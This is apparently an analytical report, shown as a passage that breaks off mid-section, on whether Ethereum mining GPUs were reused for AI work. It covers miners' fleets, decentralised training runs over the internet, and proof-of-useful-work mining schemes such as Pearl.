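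Training programs usually multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products at 32 bits to limit rounding errors. Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed in this mode, while the H100 doesn't, so the total falls to about 430,000.

Bitpro told Bloomberg in May 2023 that between 5% and 15% of mining GPUs could be repurposed for AI and related work such as computer vision and generating graphics. Bloomberg gives no method for this estimate. PC Gamer's *Cryptominers hope they can find a second life* explains that only some high-end GPUs are suitable, which suggests that Bitpro was counting cards by type, but the cut-off is unknown. Bitpro earns its money from miners' equipment, so its estimate may, if anything, be optimistic.

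If Bitpro was right and the suitable cards were about as good as an RTX 3090, there were between 0.8 and 2.5 million of them. At 71 trillion operations per second each (half the figure in the table, because of the 32-bit sums), together they would equal about 60,000 to 180,000 H100s.

The effect of the missing links between cards is hard to quantify because it depends on the job. The links hardly matter for a job that fits on one card, such as generating images. But for a training run that needs thousands of chips working closely together, the cards would have been nearly useless without new servers and a new network, and not very attractive even with them.

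The fleet's memory speed, which Ethereum's puzzle rewarded, is also a useful measure. At 8,192 bytes per attempt, the network read about 7 × 10^18 bytes per second, as much as the memory of 2.1 million H100s can supply. This matters for running language models because producing text one token at a time often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. But that speed was spread across millions of cards with small memories, so only models that fit in those memories could use it.

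### Where the cards went

Many miners switched to other coins. Kiffer and colleagues estimated how much computing power moved by tracking the hash rates of coins that GPUs could still mine. Because each coin has its own puzzle, they looked up how fast twelve popular cards solved each one and used those speeds to convert the hash rates into Ethash equivalents. They chose the conversion factors that gave the lowest totals, so their results are minimums.

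On the day of the Merge, at least 41% of Ethereum's former hash rate moved to other networks. Nearly all of it went to five coins, and most to Ethereum Classic, whose hash rate rose from about 50 to 308 TH/s. But these coins paid out far less than Ethereum had, and more miners now shared the rewards, so mining income per hash settled at about an eighth of its former level. Much of the added hash rate left within days, and the rest declined slowly over the following months.

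Even so, at least 12% of Ethereum's old hash rate was still mining other coins on 1 March 2023. If those machines were typical, that's about 2 million cards. Kiffer and colleagues found miners in online forums who kept going because they were betting on a rise in the coin's price, wanted the heat, or believed in proof of work. More cards may well have stayed in mining, for an eighth of the income, than moved to AI.

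There's no good breakdown of the remaining 88% or less. Resale prices for mining GPUs were falling even before the Merge, as one would expect if owners were selling, and a used RTX 3070 is good for playing games. Nvidia had also sold $526 million worth of GPUs made specifically for mining, according to McDonald. These have no display outputs, so gamers had little use for them. Some owners rented out their cards on online marketplaces, where some of the cards probably ran AI. Other owners must have stored theirs or thrown them away, but I know of no count of either.

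### Four companies

HIVE, a Canadian mining company, had much better hardware than the average miner. Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge* reported that HIVE had about 38,000 Nvidia cards just before the Merge, including the A4000, A5000, A6000 and A40, which are workstation and data-centre models with 16 to 48 gigabytes of memory. According to Bloomberg, a handful of miners bought such "over-qualified" chips at the height of the boom because cheaper cards had run out and Ether prices were high enough to justify the expense. The 38,000 figure excludes more than half of HIVE's Ethereum capacity, since those cards supplied only 2.8 of its 6.5 TH/s.

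HIVE also started early, and by September 2022 it was already testing some of its A40s as a cloud service. In 2023 Sharp wrote in the company's newsletter, *HIVE's Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture*, that HIVE was turning the whole fleet into cloud infrastructure. But by the middle of that year, some nine months after the Merge, the AI business was using only about 500 GPUs and earning roughly $1 million a year, Tom's Hardware reported. Those GPUs made up 1.3% of the fleet.

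HIVE had to move its cards into servers with faster processors and more storage, its chief executive, Aydin Kilic, said in Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing*. The company had ordered $6 million worth of these servers, each with room for ten GPUs. Kilic hoped they would bring annual revenue to $15 million within the year and called this a four-month return on investment. He seems to have compared revenue with the price of the servers alone, leaving out electricity, staff and the cards themselves.

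Growth turned out to be much slower. HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE Achieves FY2026 Total Revenue of $297.8 Million* (2026) reports revenue from AI and other high-performance computing of $10.0 million for the year to March 2025 and $19.5 million for the following year, when mining brought in $278.3 million. The company attributes the recent growth to a cluster of new H200 chips and to demand on rental marketplaces. Its cloud had about 5,500 GPUs in mid-2026, including the new ones, so at most about 14% of the 38,000 cards were still in use there, though more may have been earlier.

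New chips soon offered far more computing power each than the old fleet's cards. If each of the 38,000 old cards performed about 90 trillion operations per second, a speed between those of the A4000 and the A5000, the whole fleet would equal about 3,400 H100-equivalents. In May 2026, HIVE put 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips into service at a data centre in Manitoba. They provide about 1,100 H100-equivalents, a third of the old fleet's total, with little more than 1% as many chips.

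Hut 8, another Canadian miner, is a much smaller example than the headlines suggest. Blockworks reported that the company installed 180 Nvidia GPUs in a data centre in British Columbia in August 2022, a month before the Merge. Hut 8 used them to mine Ether at first but had always intended them for AI and rendering, so they are not an example of old mining hardware being reused. It had also spent $30 million on GPUs for mining in 2021, which McDonald estimates bought 20,000 to 60,000 cards, so the 180 were at most about 1% of the GPUs it owned.

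Hut 8's high-performance computing business earned $16.9 million in 2022, but only some of this came from AI clients. Jaime Leverton, its chief executive at the time, told Bloomberg that it made sense to take some of the investment in mining infrastructure and "convert it to new cards and workloads". New cards are the important part of that sentence. (Hut 8's later and much larger AI deal was a lease of data-centre space.)

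Press reports that Northern Data, a German company, built its AI cluster from old Ethereum cards are true only of the cluster's beginnings. The company's *Annual Report 2021* presents GPU mining of Ethereum as part of its profitable "Cash Case". After the Merge, Northern Data moved a share of those GPUs to cloud computing, according to *Northern Data Group* (Hayes and Thompson, 2024), an analysts' note that the company paid for. The note doesn't give the number or type of cards. Cloud computing brought in €1.6 million of the company's €193 million revenue in 2022, while the end of Ethereum mining forced it to write down the value of its hardware substantially.

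The large cluster came from new purchases. Northern Data spent €730 million on H100s in 2023, according to Edison Investment Research's *Northern Data Group*. Nvidia only began shipping H100s after the Merge, so these can't have been old Ethereum cards. The company expected to finish installing them in the third quarter of 2024, two years after its Ethereum mining ended.

CoreWeave is the most famous former miner, and people often treat its success as proof that mining cards can be turned into an AI business. Its founders bought their first GPU in 2016 and mined with it on a pool table in their Manhattan office, according to Runtime. The following year they founded a mining company, Atlantic Crypto, which was at one point the largest Ethereum miner in the United States. In 2019, when cryptocurrency prices had collapsed, they renamed it CoreWeave and raised money to buy as many GPUs as possible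 from struggling miners, betting that AI would need them, according to *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to Wall Street's A.I. Bellwether* (2025).

Old mining cards helped to start CoreWeave, an AI company. The Block reported that CoreWeave had begun to move into cloud computing three years before the Merge, and that mining still brought in $9.7 million, or 61% of its revenue, before the Merge ended it. Fortune (2024) gave its valuation as $19 billion in May 2024. Used graphics cards would not have justified that price. CoreWeave had gone on to buy Nvidia's newest data-centre chips in very large numbers, and it mainly kept from mining its experience of running GPUs and a head start with customers.

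Ethan Vera of Luxor, a company that serves Bitcoin miners, told Bloomberg that miners would struggle to compete with Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds already had the software tools and support staff that AI customers expect. He thought miners' knowledge of energy management might give them an edge, but that only the most capable would succeed in switching to AI.

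## Can scattered mining machines be joined into one training run?

Miners with graphics cards could leave them where they are and connect them to other people's over the internet instead of building a data centre. Several groups have trained models this way, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters. But the participants in that run used data-centre servers, and most of the cards that mined Ethereum would have been too small to join any of the runs described below.

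### Why miners can work alone

Because mining attempts are independent, miners hardly need to communicate. Each puts a different payment address or number into the block's first transaction, so no two search the same headers, and they only need to hear when someone has won a block. Doubling the number of machines therefore doubles the number of attempts, even if the machines are on different continents.

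The usual way to split training across machines is data parallelism, in which every node (a participant's machine or group of machines) holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of each batch. The nodes must average their gradients before any of them can take the next step, and each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights.

Strangers' work is also harder to check in training than in mining. Anyone can verify a winning block header by computing one hash, but no known test takes as little computation to show whether a stranger computed a gradient honestly.

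### Training at 60 Mbps

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) has an example of what plain data parallelism would mean over home internet connections. It uses a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. Each node has to send and receive one number per parameter for every update. With 32-bit numbers and a typical home upload speed of 60 million bits per second (Mbps), that takes

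2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbps ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

per update, and about 5,000 years for the whole run. This is communication time alone, so faster chips would not shorten it. Better connections would help, but even at 500 Mbps the run would take more than 600 years. Working backwards, Epoch AI finds that the largest model that nodes could synchronise within ten minutes at 60 Mbps has about 600 million parameters.

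Data centres avoid the problem with much faster links. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) gives speeds of hundreds of Mbps for ordinary internet connections and hundreds of thousands of Mbps within a data centre. Delay also matters. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that round trips over the internet take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, while data-centre training assumes a few microseconds.

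### Synchronising less often

The main remedy is to let each node work alone for longer. In a method called DiLoCo, every node starts with the same weights and updates them many times using its own data. It then calculates how much its weights have changed. The nodes average these changes, use the result to update the shared model, and start again from there.

With 500 local updates between synchronisations, DiLoCo needs a five-hundredth of the communication, so the 5,000 years in the example become about ten. The method is not equivalent to ordinary training, because the copies of the model drift apart between synchronisations. The loss of quality was small in the original experiments, but those only went up to 400 million parameters. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) extended them to 1.1 billion and concluded that further work was needed to use so many local updates effectively.

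A more serious problem is that DiLoCo becomes less efficient as nodes join. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight lowers model quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model. For 17 million nodes, roughly the number of cards that mined Ethereum, the factor would be about 26. This extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, so it isn't a forecast, but it shows that adding machines to a training run is very different from adding them to a mining network.

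DiLoCo also requires every node to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.15 terabytes of memory, as much as 144 RTX 3070s have together.

### Sending smaller updates

Nodes can also compress what they send. *OpenDiLoCo* found no noticeable drop in performance from using 16-bit numbers in place of 32-bit ones, and later runs used 8 bits or fewer. With 4-bit numbers and 500 local updates, communication in the DeepSeek example would take a little over a year.

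Another option is to send only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which each node sent 64 of every 4,096 values. A value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, which comes to

14 bits × 64 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter,

or 146 times less than sending every value at 32 bits. The nodes also made 30 local updates between synchronisations, so the total saving was more than 4,000-fold.

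The node can discard more than 98% of the values because it keeps a running total of what it didn't send and adds it to the next update, so a small change that persists will eventually go out. Compression still makes the updates less accurate. Epoch AI judges the harm from these methods to be modest so far, but notes that many of them haven't been tested at large scale or in combination.

Nodes can hide some of the remaining delay by synchronising one part of the model while they continue to train. The chips spend less time waiting for data, but the nodes still exchange the same amount.

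### Splitting the model

A small graphics card can take part if it only has to hold a piece of the model. In pipeline parallelism, each node holds a few layers. It processes a batch of text, passes the intermediate results to the node with the next layers, and later sends error signals back to the node with the previous layers.

Communication grows more slowly than computation as models get larger, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data that passes between nodes but quadruples the arithmetic. But at the sizes people have tried, there is still far too much data for a home connection. In the 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham and colleagues trained at the company Pluralis, one 4,096-token text produces about 670 million bits at each boundary between nodes. Sending them takes over three seconds at 200 Mbps, while a node typically needs less than 0.3 seconds to do its computation.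 Pluralis therefore restricted the layers' outputs to a form that takes up a hundredth of the space, which cut the transfer time to about 0.03 seconds.

Several nodes held copies of each piece of the model, and those copies had to stay similar. Every 20 steps, the nodes averaged a different 5% of their weights in the background, instead of exchanging gradients at every step. Averaging all the weights therefore took 400 steps.

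The method adds a new weakness because the whole pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest piece. In the Pluralis run, the last piece was the slowest. The company chose not to add nodes there because more copies would have drifted further apart, and it expected the slower learning to outweigh the gain in speed.

### Letting remote machines generate samples

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered machines. At this stage of training, a model that can already write text tries to solve problems, a program scores its answers, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating the answers takes much of the computing time, and each machine can do it separately.

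*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest run of this type, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model. Contributors downloaded the current weights, generated answers to maths and programming problems, and sent them to a group of trusted central machines, which updated the model. The contributors didn't have to wait for each update, because answers from slightly outdated weights are still useful. So that strangers' work could be checked, contributors sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal results with every answer. A trusted machine could check this fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the contributor had produced the answer.

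According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes contributed, and together they did four times as much computation as the central machines, which did the remaining fifth. The run also depended on QwQ-32B, a model that somebody else had already trained. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the final model was better than QwQ-32B, but the method suits only tasks where a program can check the answers.

Mining cards are a poor fit even here. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 64 gigabytes, but a rig with six RTX 3070s has only 48 gigabytes of GPU memory. Downloading a new version takes 43 minutes at 200 Mbps.

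Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, also trained its successor with reinforcement learning. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a model with more than 100 billion parameters, again based on an existing model. Epoch AI reports that this time the company used a centralised cluster, although it had already shown that decentralised reinforcement learning worked.

### The runs so far

Detailed public reports exist for three runs in which a language model was trained from scratch over the internet. The compute for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B was calculated with the 6 × N × D rule, while Pluralis measured the compute for its own run.

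| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants at one time | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 17 on average, expected to have 8 B200s or more each | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | about 60 contributors' machines and 44 of Pluralis's | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |

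*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's first large training run. The servers trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then took one to seven minutes to synchronise. Making 100 local updates per round and sending the results as 8-bit numbers cut the data exchanged 400-fold. The chips were busy 83% of the time when the servers were spread across continents, and 96% when they were all in the United States.

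The model performed no better than expected from its compute. Lidin and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. It scored 32.7%, while Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, trained with about 1.4 times the compute, scored 41.7%. The two had nearly the same scores on several other tests. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter decentralised model from Nous Research, scored only 24.2% on MMLU after training on 1.2 trillion tokens, so a decentralised model can be large and still perform poorly.

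Covenant-72B did much better. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but it scored lower on some other tests, including HellaSwag, which is about everyday situations (80.6% against 84.3%). LLaMA-2-70B was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. But it dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to select better data, so Lidin and colleagues rightly warn that the comparison isn't controlled. Still, the result shows that heavy compression needn't ruin a model of this size.

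Anyone with suitable hardware could join that run, and participants earned tokens on a blockchain called Bittensor. A validator tested their updates on small samples of data. It penalised updates that improved the model more on random data than on the participant's assigned data, a pattern that suggests copying.

Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication, with uploads limited to 110 Mbps and downloads to 500 Mbps. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because a compressed update was about 2 gigabytes, which takes over 140 seconds to upload at 110 Mbps. Perhaps the limits applied to each GPU rather than each participant. Every participant also had to download the others' updates, which came to about 40 gigabytes per round with 20 participants. With 1,000 participants it would be 2 terabytes, so a much larger network would need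 a different way of sharing updates.

Pluralis-8B is the closest of the three to the usual idea of pooling mining cards. It ran from 14 May to 23 June 2026, mostly on individual consumer and workstation cards, and 330 contributors' nodes took part at some point. (Pluralis had trained a different 8-billion-parameter model in 2025.) Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run survived the sudden loss of many nodes at once. For the same rated chip speed, it processed 63% as many tokens as a comparable run on H100s in a data centre.

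Its final training error was slightly higher than that of a centralised reference run, which Avraham and colleagues tracked for a little under half as many steps. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison measures only the harm done by unreliable, scattered machines, not how much better the model would have been without compression.

Few old mining machines could have joined even this run. Contributors needed a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory, a 200 Mbps download speed and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Many Ethereum rigs have 8-gigabyte cards, which fall well short of the memory requirement. Pluralis could have cut the model into smaller pieces to fit them, but then each text would have had to cross the internet more often. An RTX 3090 has enough memory, but nobody seems to have contributed one. Nvidia released every type of card in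 the contributors' fleet after the Merge, so none of those cards can have mined Ethereum.

The pool was also small. Its machines, including Pluralis's own, had a combined rated speed of about 40 H100s. Only Pluralis ran the first and last pieces of the model, and those pieces alone accounted for 30% of the total.

As of early October 2026, no larger completed run with a comparable public report seems to have followed Covenant-72B. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, using 1,000 Mbps connections, and announced in March 2026 that it was retraining the model publicly. That model would be larger than Covenant-72B, but its training run may not have been, because compute also depends on the number of tokens. Epoch AI didn't include it among the largest runs in December 2025. At a Bittensor conference in September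 2026, a team called Chutes announced an 8-billion-parameter run on RTX 5090 cards that it said had cost $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), published in October, still treats firewalls, incompatible software and mixed hardware as open problems for institutions that want to pool their GPUs.

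### Could such a network reach the frontier?

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that decentralised training at the scale of the largest AI models is probably technically feasible, but that the networks are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

The technical half of this judgement starts from INTELLECT-1. Using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of them would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. Larger models need more data, so training would take about 64 times as much compute. Synchronising in the background could double the model's size again and quadruple the compute. Together, these steps would reach about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, still a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Reaching Grok 4's scale would depend on methods that Epoch AI lists but doesn't quantify, so "feasible" is best read as meaning that nobody has found a hard limit.

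The argument about computing power is stronger. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for the largest AI training runs, but the decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years, after 2030.

The trend hasn't continued. The largest runs that Epoch AI counted in December 2025 used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and growth of 20 times a year would have raised that to more than 5 × 10^24 by October 2026. Covenant-72B used about a tenth of that amount. Ten months is a short time, and one large run could restore the trend, but the evidence so far favours Epoch AI's pessimism about computing power.

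The gap may also be wider than Epoch AI thought. It estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B ran at an effective 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a leading data centre. Figures that Lidin and colleagues published later imply a much lower speed. With 17 participants, a round covered about 200 million tokens in 21 minutes, which comes to 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. By that measure, the data centre is more than 4,000 times faster.

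### Folding@home and Bitcoin

To estimate how large a decentralised network could become, Epoch AI looked at two existing ones. One is Folding@home, whose volunteers donate computing time to simulate proteins. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A training run at that speed would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 but 25 times less than the amount used for Grok 4.

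This comparison is generous because the peak came in early 2020, when people joined to help with COVID-19 research. A company that wants to train a language model can't count on the same goodwill for 100 days. Folding@home also gives volunteers tasks they can complete separately, much as miners do, so the amount of hardware they lent doesn't show how much could be used to train a single model.

Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's infrastructure at about $30 billion. That sum would pay for an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The estimate multiplies the network's hash rate, 943 exahashes per second (EH/s), by the roughly $30 million per EH/s that the mining company IREN gave as the cost of new capacity.

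IREN assumes that ASICs cost $18.90 per terahash per second, or $18.9 million per exahash per second, and that power and buildings add about $11 million. For the whole network, that is about $18 billion for chips that can't train neural networks and $11 billion for sites. The total of roughly $30 billion is a replacement cost at late-2024 prices, so the owners couldn't sell their old machines for that much and buy AI chips with the proceeds.

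Bitcoin does show that a cryptocurrency can lead strangers to spend tens of billions of dollars on hardware. Perhaps a coin that rewards training could do the same, and Bittensor is an attempt to. But Bitcoin's buyers have supported its price for many years, while Bittensor is much smaller and still depends heavily on subsidies. Wu reports that its leading sub-network, which belongs to Chutes, pays out 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as it earns from customers. If the token's price fell, many of the machines would probably leave.

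The case for the upper end of Epoch AI's range of 30 to 3,000 times today's networks is therefore fairly weak. Reaching the lower end would require only another project as popular as Folding@home, but reaching the upper end would require a new coin with rewards on the scale of Bitcoin's, and miners who spend those rewards on AI chips.

### Registered devices and working ones

Networks that rent out other people's hardware often advertise how many devices have signed up, which a forecaster could easily mistake for their computing power. If each device were as fast as an RTX 3090, the 327,000 registered with io.net would equal about 23,000 H100s, but the 2,000 to 7,000 active on a typical day would equal only 140 to 500. Wu points out that some gap is normal because any rental market has more supply than customers at a given moment. But no independent body checks such figures, and an active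 device may have little memory, have a slow connection, or be busy with another customer's work.

The training runs' headline numbers also exceed the number of machines at work. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, but on average only 17 took part in each round. The 3.3 million requests to join Pluralis's run came from 612 internet addresses. If each address had supplied one machine as fast as the average machine in the middle of the pipeline, together they would have equalled about 220 H100s.

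## Can mining be redesigned so that its work is matrix multiplication?

An alternative to adapting mining hardware to AI is to change the mining puzzle so that miners earn coins for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of neural network training. Researchers call this proof of useful work. It long looked out of reach, but a scheme published in 2025 seems to achieve it for matrix multiplication, and Pearl, a coin built on that scheme, launched in April 2026. Pearl's miners can do useful AI work, but the evidence so far suggests that hardly any of them do.

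### What a mining puzzle needs

Like Bitcoin's puzzle, a replacement would have to be hard to solve, easy to check and adjustable in difficulty. Anyone should be able to check a solution, even years later, without trusting somebody else. Each attempt must also be tied to the current block and to one miner, so that miners can't prepare solutions in advance, steal them from each other or use the same work twice.

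Mining also has to be a lottery. A miner with 1% of the computing power should win about 1% of the blocks, which wouldn't happen in a race that the fastest machine always won.

The idea of making computational puzzles useful is older than Bitcoin. In 1992, Dwork and Naor suggested deterring spam by making senders do a small computation for each email, and wrote that it would be exciting if the computation also served another purpose.

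Pairing a useful job with an ordinary hash puzzle fails because a miner can skip the job and solve only the puzzle, which gives the same chance of winning for less computation, as Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025) explain in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*. The useful job must therefore be the lottery itself, and taking part in the lottery must add very little computation to the job. A 2017 design by Ball and colleagues made honest miners solve many versions of a problem to prove that they had solved one, and a later version of that paper dropped the claim of usefulness. In 2019, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin thought a proof of useful work was "probably not feasible".

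### Why training makes a poor puzzle

Training looks promising because a good model is hard to produce but fairly easy to test. Baldominos and Saez proposed an early design of this type, Coin.AI, in 2019. A block was valid if it came with a neural network that performed well enough, and the required performance fell gradually until somebody reached it. To prevent miners from reusing old models, a hash of the block determined the network's architecture. In *SEDULity*, Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025) object that setting the architecture this way makes the models much worse, and that the design needed a central platform to test them.

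Cao and colleagues compare nine earlier proposals for mining by training and find serious problems with all of them. Most are contests in which all miners train a model for the same task and only one wins. Suppose there are five miners with 20 units of computing power each. In Bitcoin their attempts add up, so an attacker needs more than 100 units to outpace them. In a contest to finish first, they all do the same job, so 80 units are wasted and an attacker needs only a little over 20. If one miner had 40 units and the others had 15 each, that miner would win nearly every block.

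The difficulty is also hard to adjust, since nobody can predict how much computation a model will need to reach a given accuracy. The test questions have to stay secret until the miners have committed to their models, or the miners would train on the questions. This requires deadlines, but someone who joins the network later can't check whether everyone met them.

An alternative is to check the computation instead of the finished model. In 2021, Jia and colleagues suggested that miners save the model's weights at regular intervals during training, so that a checker can repeat some of the steps between saves. Other researchers then found a way to fake these records with much less work than actually training the model.

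### A lottery inside a multiplication

Komargodski and colleagues start from two n × n tables of numbers, A and B, that a miner wants to multiply. The procedure has four steps:

1. The miner hashes the current block's data together with A and B, and uses the result to generate two tables of random-looking noise, E and F.
2. The miner adds the noise and multiplies the noisy tables, (A + E) × (B + F), one square tile at a time.
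3. The miner hashes the intermediate results. A hash below the target wins the block.
4. The miner subtracts the effect of the noise, which leaves A × B.

The last step uses the identity

A × B = (A + E) × (B + F) − [A × F + E × (B + F)]

which also holds for single numbers. With A = 3, B = 5, E = 2 and F = 4, the noisy product is 5 × 9 = 45, the correction is 3 × 4 + 2 × 9 = 30, and the difference is 15.

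The noise depends on the block, so miners can't do the work in advance. But with ordinary random noise, the correction would require two more full multiplications. An honest miner would then do three multiplications, while a cheat who didn't need A × B would do only one.

The scheme therefore uses noise tables E and F that have low rank, which means that each is the product of a tall table with only r columns and a wide table with only r rows. To multiply something by E, the miner can multiply by the two thin tables in turn, which takes far fewer operations if r is much smaller than n.

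This structure creates a loophole, because a miner could cheat by filling A and B with zeros. Only E × F would remain, which is also quick to compute from the thin tables. Komargodski and colleagues close the loophole by making miners hash the intermediate results, which this shortcut doesn't produce, instead of the final one. When a computer multiplies in r × r tiles, it builds each tile of the answer by adding n/r products, and the miner has to hash the running total after each addition. There are (n/r)³ running totals in all, or 32,768 for n = 4,096 and r = 128. Each one can also serve as a separate lottery ticket, so larger multiplications give miners more chances to win.

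### Overhead and security

Komargodski and colleagues claim that the overhead approaches zero as the tables grow. The procedure as they write it has seven thin multiplications, each of which costs r/n as much as the full one. With r = 128 and n = 4,096, they add

7 × 128 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 22%

to the work. At n = 40,000, about the largest size that the paper mentions for language models, they add only 2%. Hashing comes on top of this. For r = 128, there is one number to hash for every 256 operations of the multiplication. The overhead is small for very large tables, but it isn't negligible for every multiplication in a real model.

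Only the matrix multiplication in training can earn coins. In benchmarks by Komargodski and colleagues, it made up at least half of the computing load in typical training and often 70–80%. Their scheme also assumes exact arithmetic, but most training uses floating-point numbers, which computers round as they go. Subtracting the noise would therefore not give exactly A × B. Two machines might also get slightly different running totals, and therefore completely different hashes.

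Others can check a winning block by repeating the multiplication, which they need to do only once per block. In a shorter version of the paper with the same title, Komargodski and Weinstein (2026) suggest that the winner could attach a short cryptographic proof instead. Some of these proofs also hide A and B, which would matter to a company whose tables contain its model's weights or its customers' data.

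The scheme's security depends on the unproven assumption that nobody can compute all the running totals much faster than an honest miner does. Each tile of noise looks completely random by itself, so there is no shortcut for computing any single product of tiles. But the tiles are related, because they all come from the same thin tables, and an attacker might be able to exploit this. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that doing so would take as much computation as the multiplication.

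Their formal assumption rules out only shortcuts whose advantage grows with the size of the tables. It allows a shortcut that always saves 20%, which would matter a great deal to miners and is about as much as AsicBoost can save in Bitcoin. Bitcoin also relies on an unproven assumption, that SHA-256 has no large shortcuts, but people have had strong financial reasons to look for them since Bitcoin's early years. They have had strong financial reasons to look for shortcuts here only since Pearl's launch.

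### Two designs with paying customers

SEDULity, Cao and colleagues' design, does use training as the puzzle, but without a contest. Users post and pay for training tasks, which the network assigns to miners at random. Each miner trains in stages, and before each stage prepares a candidate block whose hash determines the order of the training data. After the stage, the miner hashes the new weights together with the previous block's hash, and the block is valid if the result is below a target. Each stage therefore gives the miner one chance to produce a valid block, and miners with different tasks don't duplicate each other's work.

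The design's weak point is checking the winner's work. The other miners first compute a quick hash to reject obvious fakes, but then each must download the data and starting weights and repeat the winning stage. With 1,000 miners and an average of 10,000 stages per block, this would add 10% to the total work, plus the downloads. Repeating a stage must also give the same weights, so miners need identical software or must agree to ignore differences in the last digits. Cao and colleagues tested the design only in simulations. The design also doesn't make all the work useful, because a miner waiting for a new task may retrain an old stage to get another ticket.

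*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar, 2026) proposes PoML, a system that uses inference (running a trained model) rather than training. Users send questions to a common pool, and miners pick some at random and answer them with a public model. The model's random choices depend on the current block, so old or stolen answers don't help. They also depend on the miner's previous answer, which stops miners from rearranging finished answers to get more tickets in the mining lottery. Miners encrypt each answer for the user who asked and attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they ran the model correctly without revealing the answer.

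Miners who don't win a block can still submit their answers for a smaller reward. Some will have answered the same questions, but less than 5% of the work was duplicated in the experiments with 100 times as many questions as miners.

PoML needs models for which earlier work doesn't greatly reduce the computation needed for new answers. Wong and colleagues argue formally that a class of image generators meets this requirement. For language models, they have only experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. When they added a little noise to the input, two runs on the same prompt produced different text after five tokens more than 99% of the time. This doesn't rule out reusing part of the computation. Zero-knowledge proofs for large models also take a lot of computation to produce.

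| Design | Useful work | Who chooses it | How others check a block | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (2025) | Any large multiplication | The miner | Repeat the multiplication or check a short proof | A live network |
| SEDULity (2025) | Stages of training | The network, from paid tasks | Repeat one stage | Simulations |
| PoML (2026) | Answers to questions | Chance, from users' requests | Check a zero-knowledge proof | Simulations |

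The designs differ most in who chooses the work. In SEDULity and PoML, it normally comes from someone who will pay for the result. In the matrix scheme, miners choose their own matrices, which makes the scheme simpler and more flexible but also lets them multiply random numbers.

### Pearl's launch

Pearl is the first large test of such a scheme. Weinstein, one of its inventors, runs Pearl Research Labs, the company behind the coin. According to *Pearl (PRL)* (Philpot, 2026), an article published by the mining company Luxor, the network launched on 27 April 2026 with software adapted from Bitcoin's. On 15 May, the cloud company Together AI began offering a 31-billion-parameter language model at more than 25% below its usual price, with Pearl's coins expected to make up the difference. Weinstein said that Pearl "changes the unit economics of AI", because the same GPU work would produce both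 a sellable result and coins.

A mining rush followed, and the coin's price peaked near $1.65 on 29 May. People rented GPUs by the hour and connected them to a mining pool. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) reported that the estimated revenue from an RTX 5090 had already fallen from $33.80 to $17.19 a day as more miners joined.

### What Basu measured

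The main evidence on what these GPUs were doing comes from Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, a preprint based on experiments that cost about $50. Basu works at the National Institute of Electronics and Information Technology in New Delhi and the Indian Institute of Information Technology Allahabad. (Press reports that name Cornell University seem to have confused the author's employer with the host of the preprint server.)

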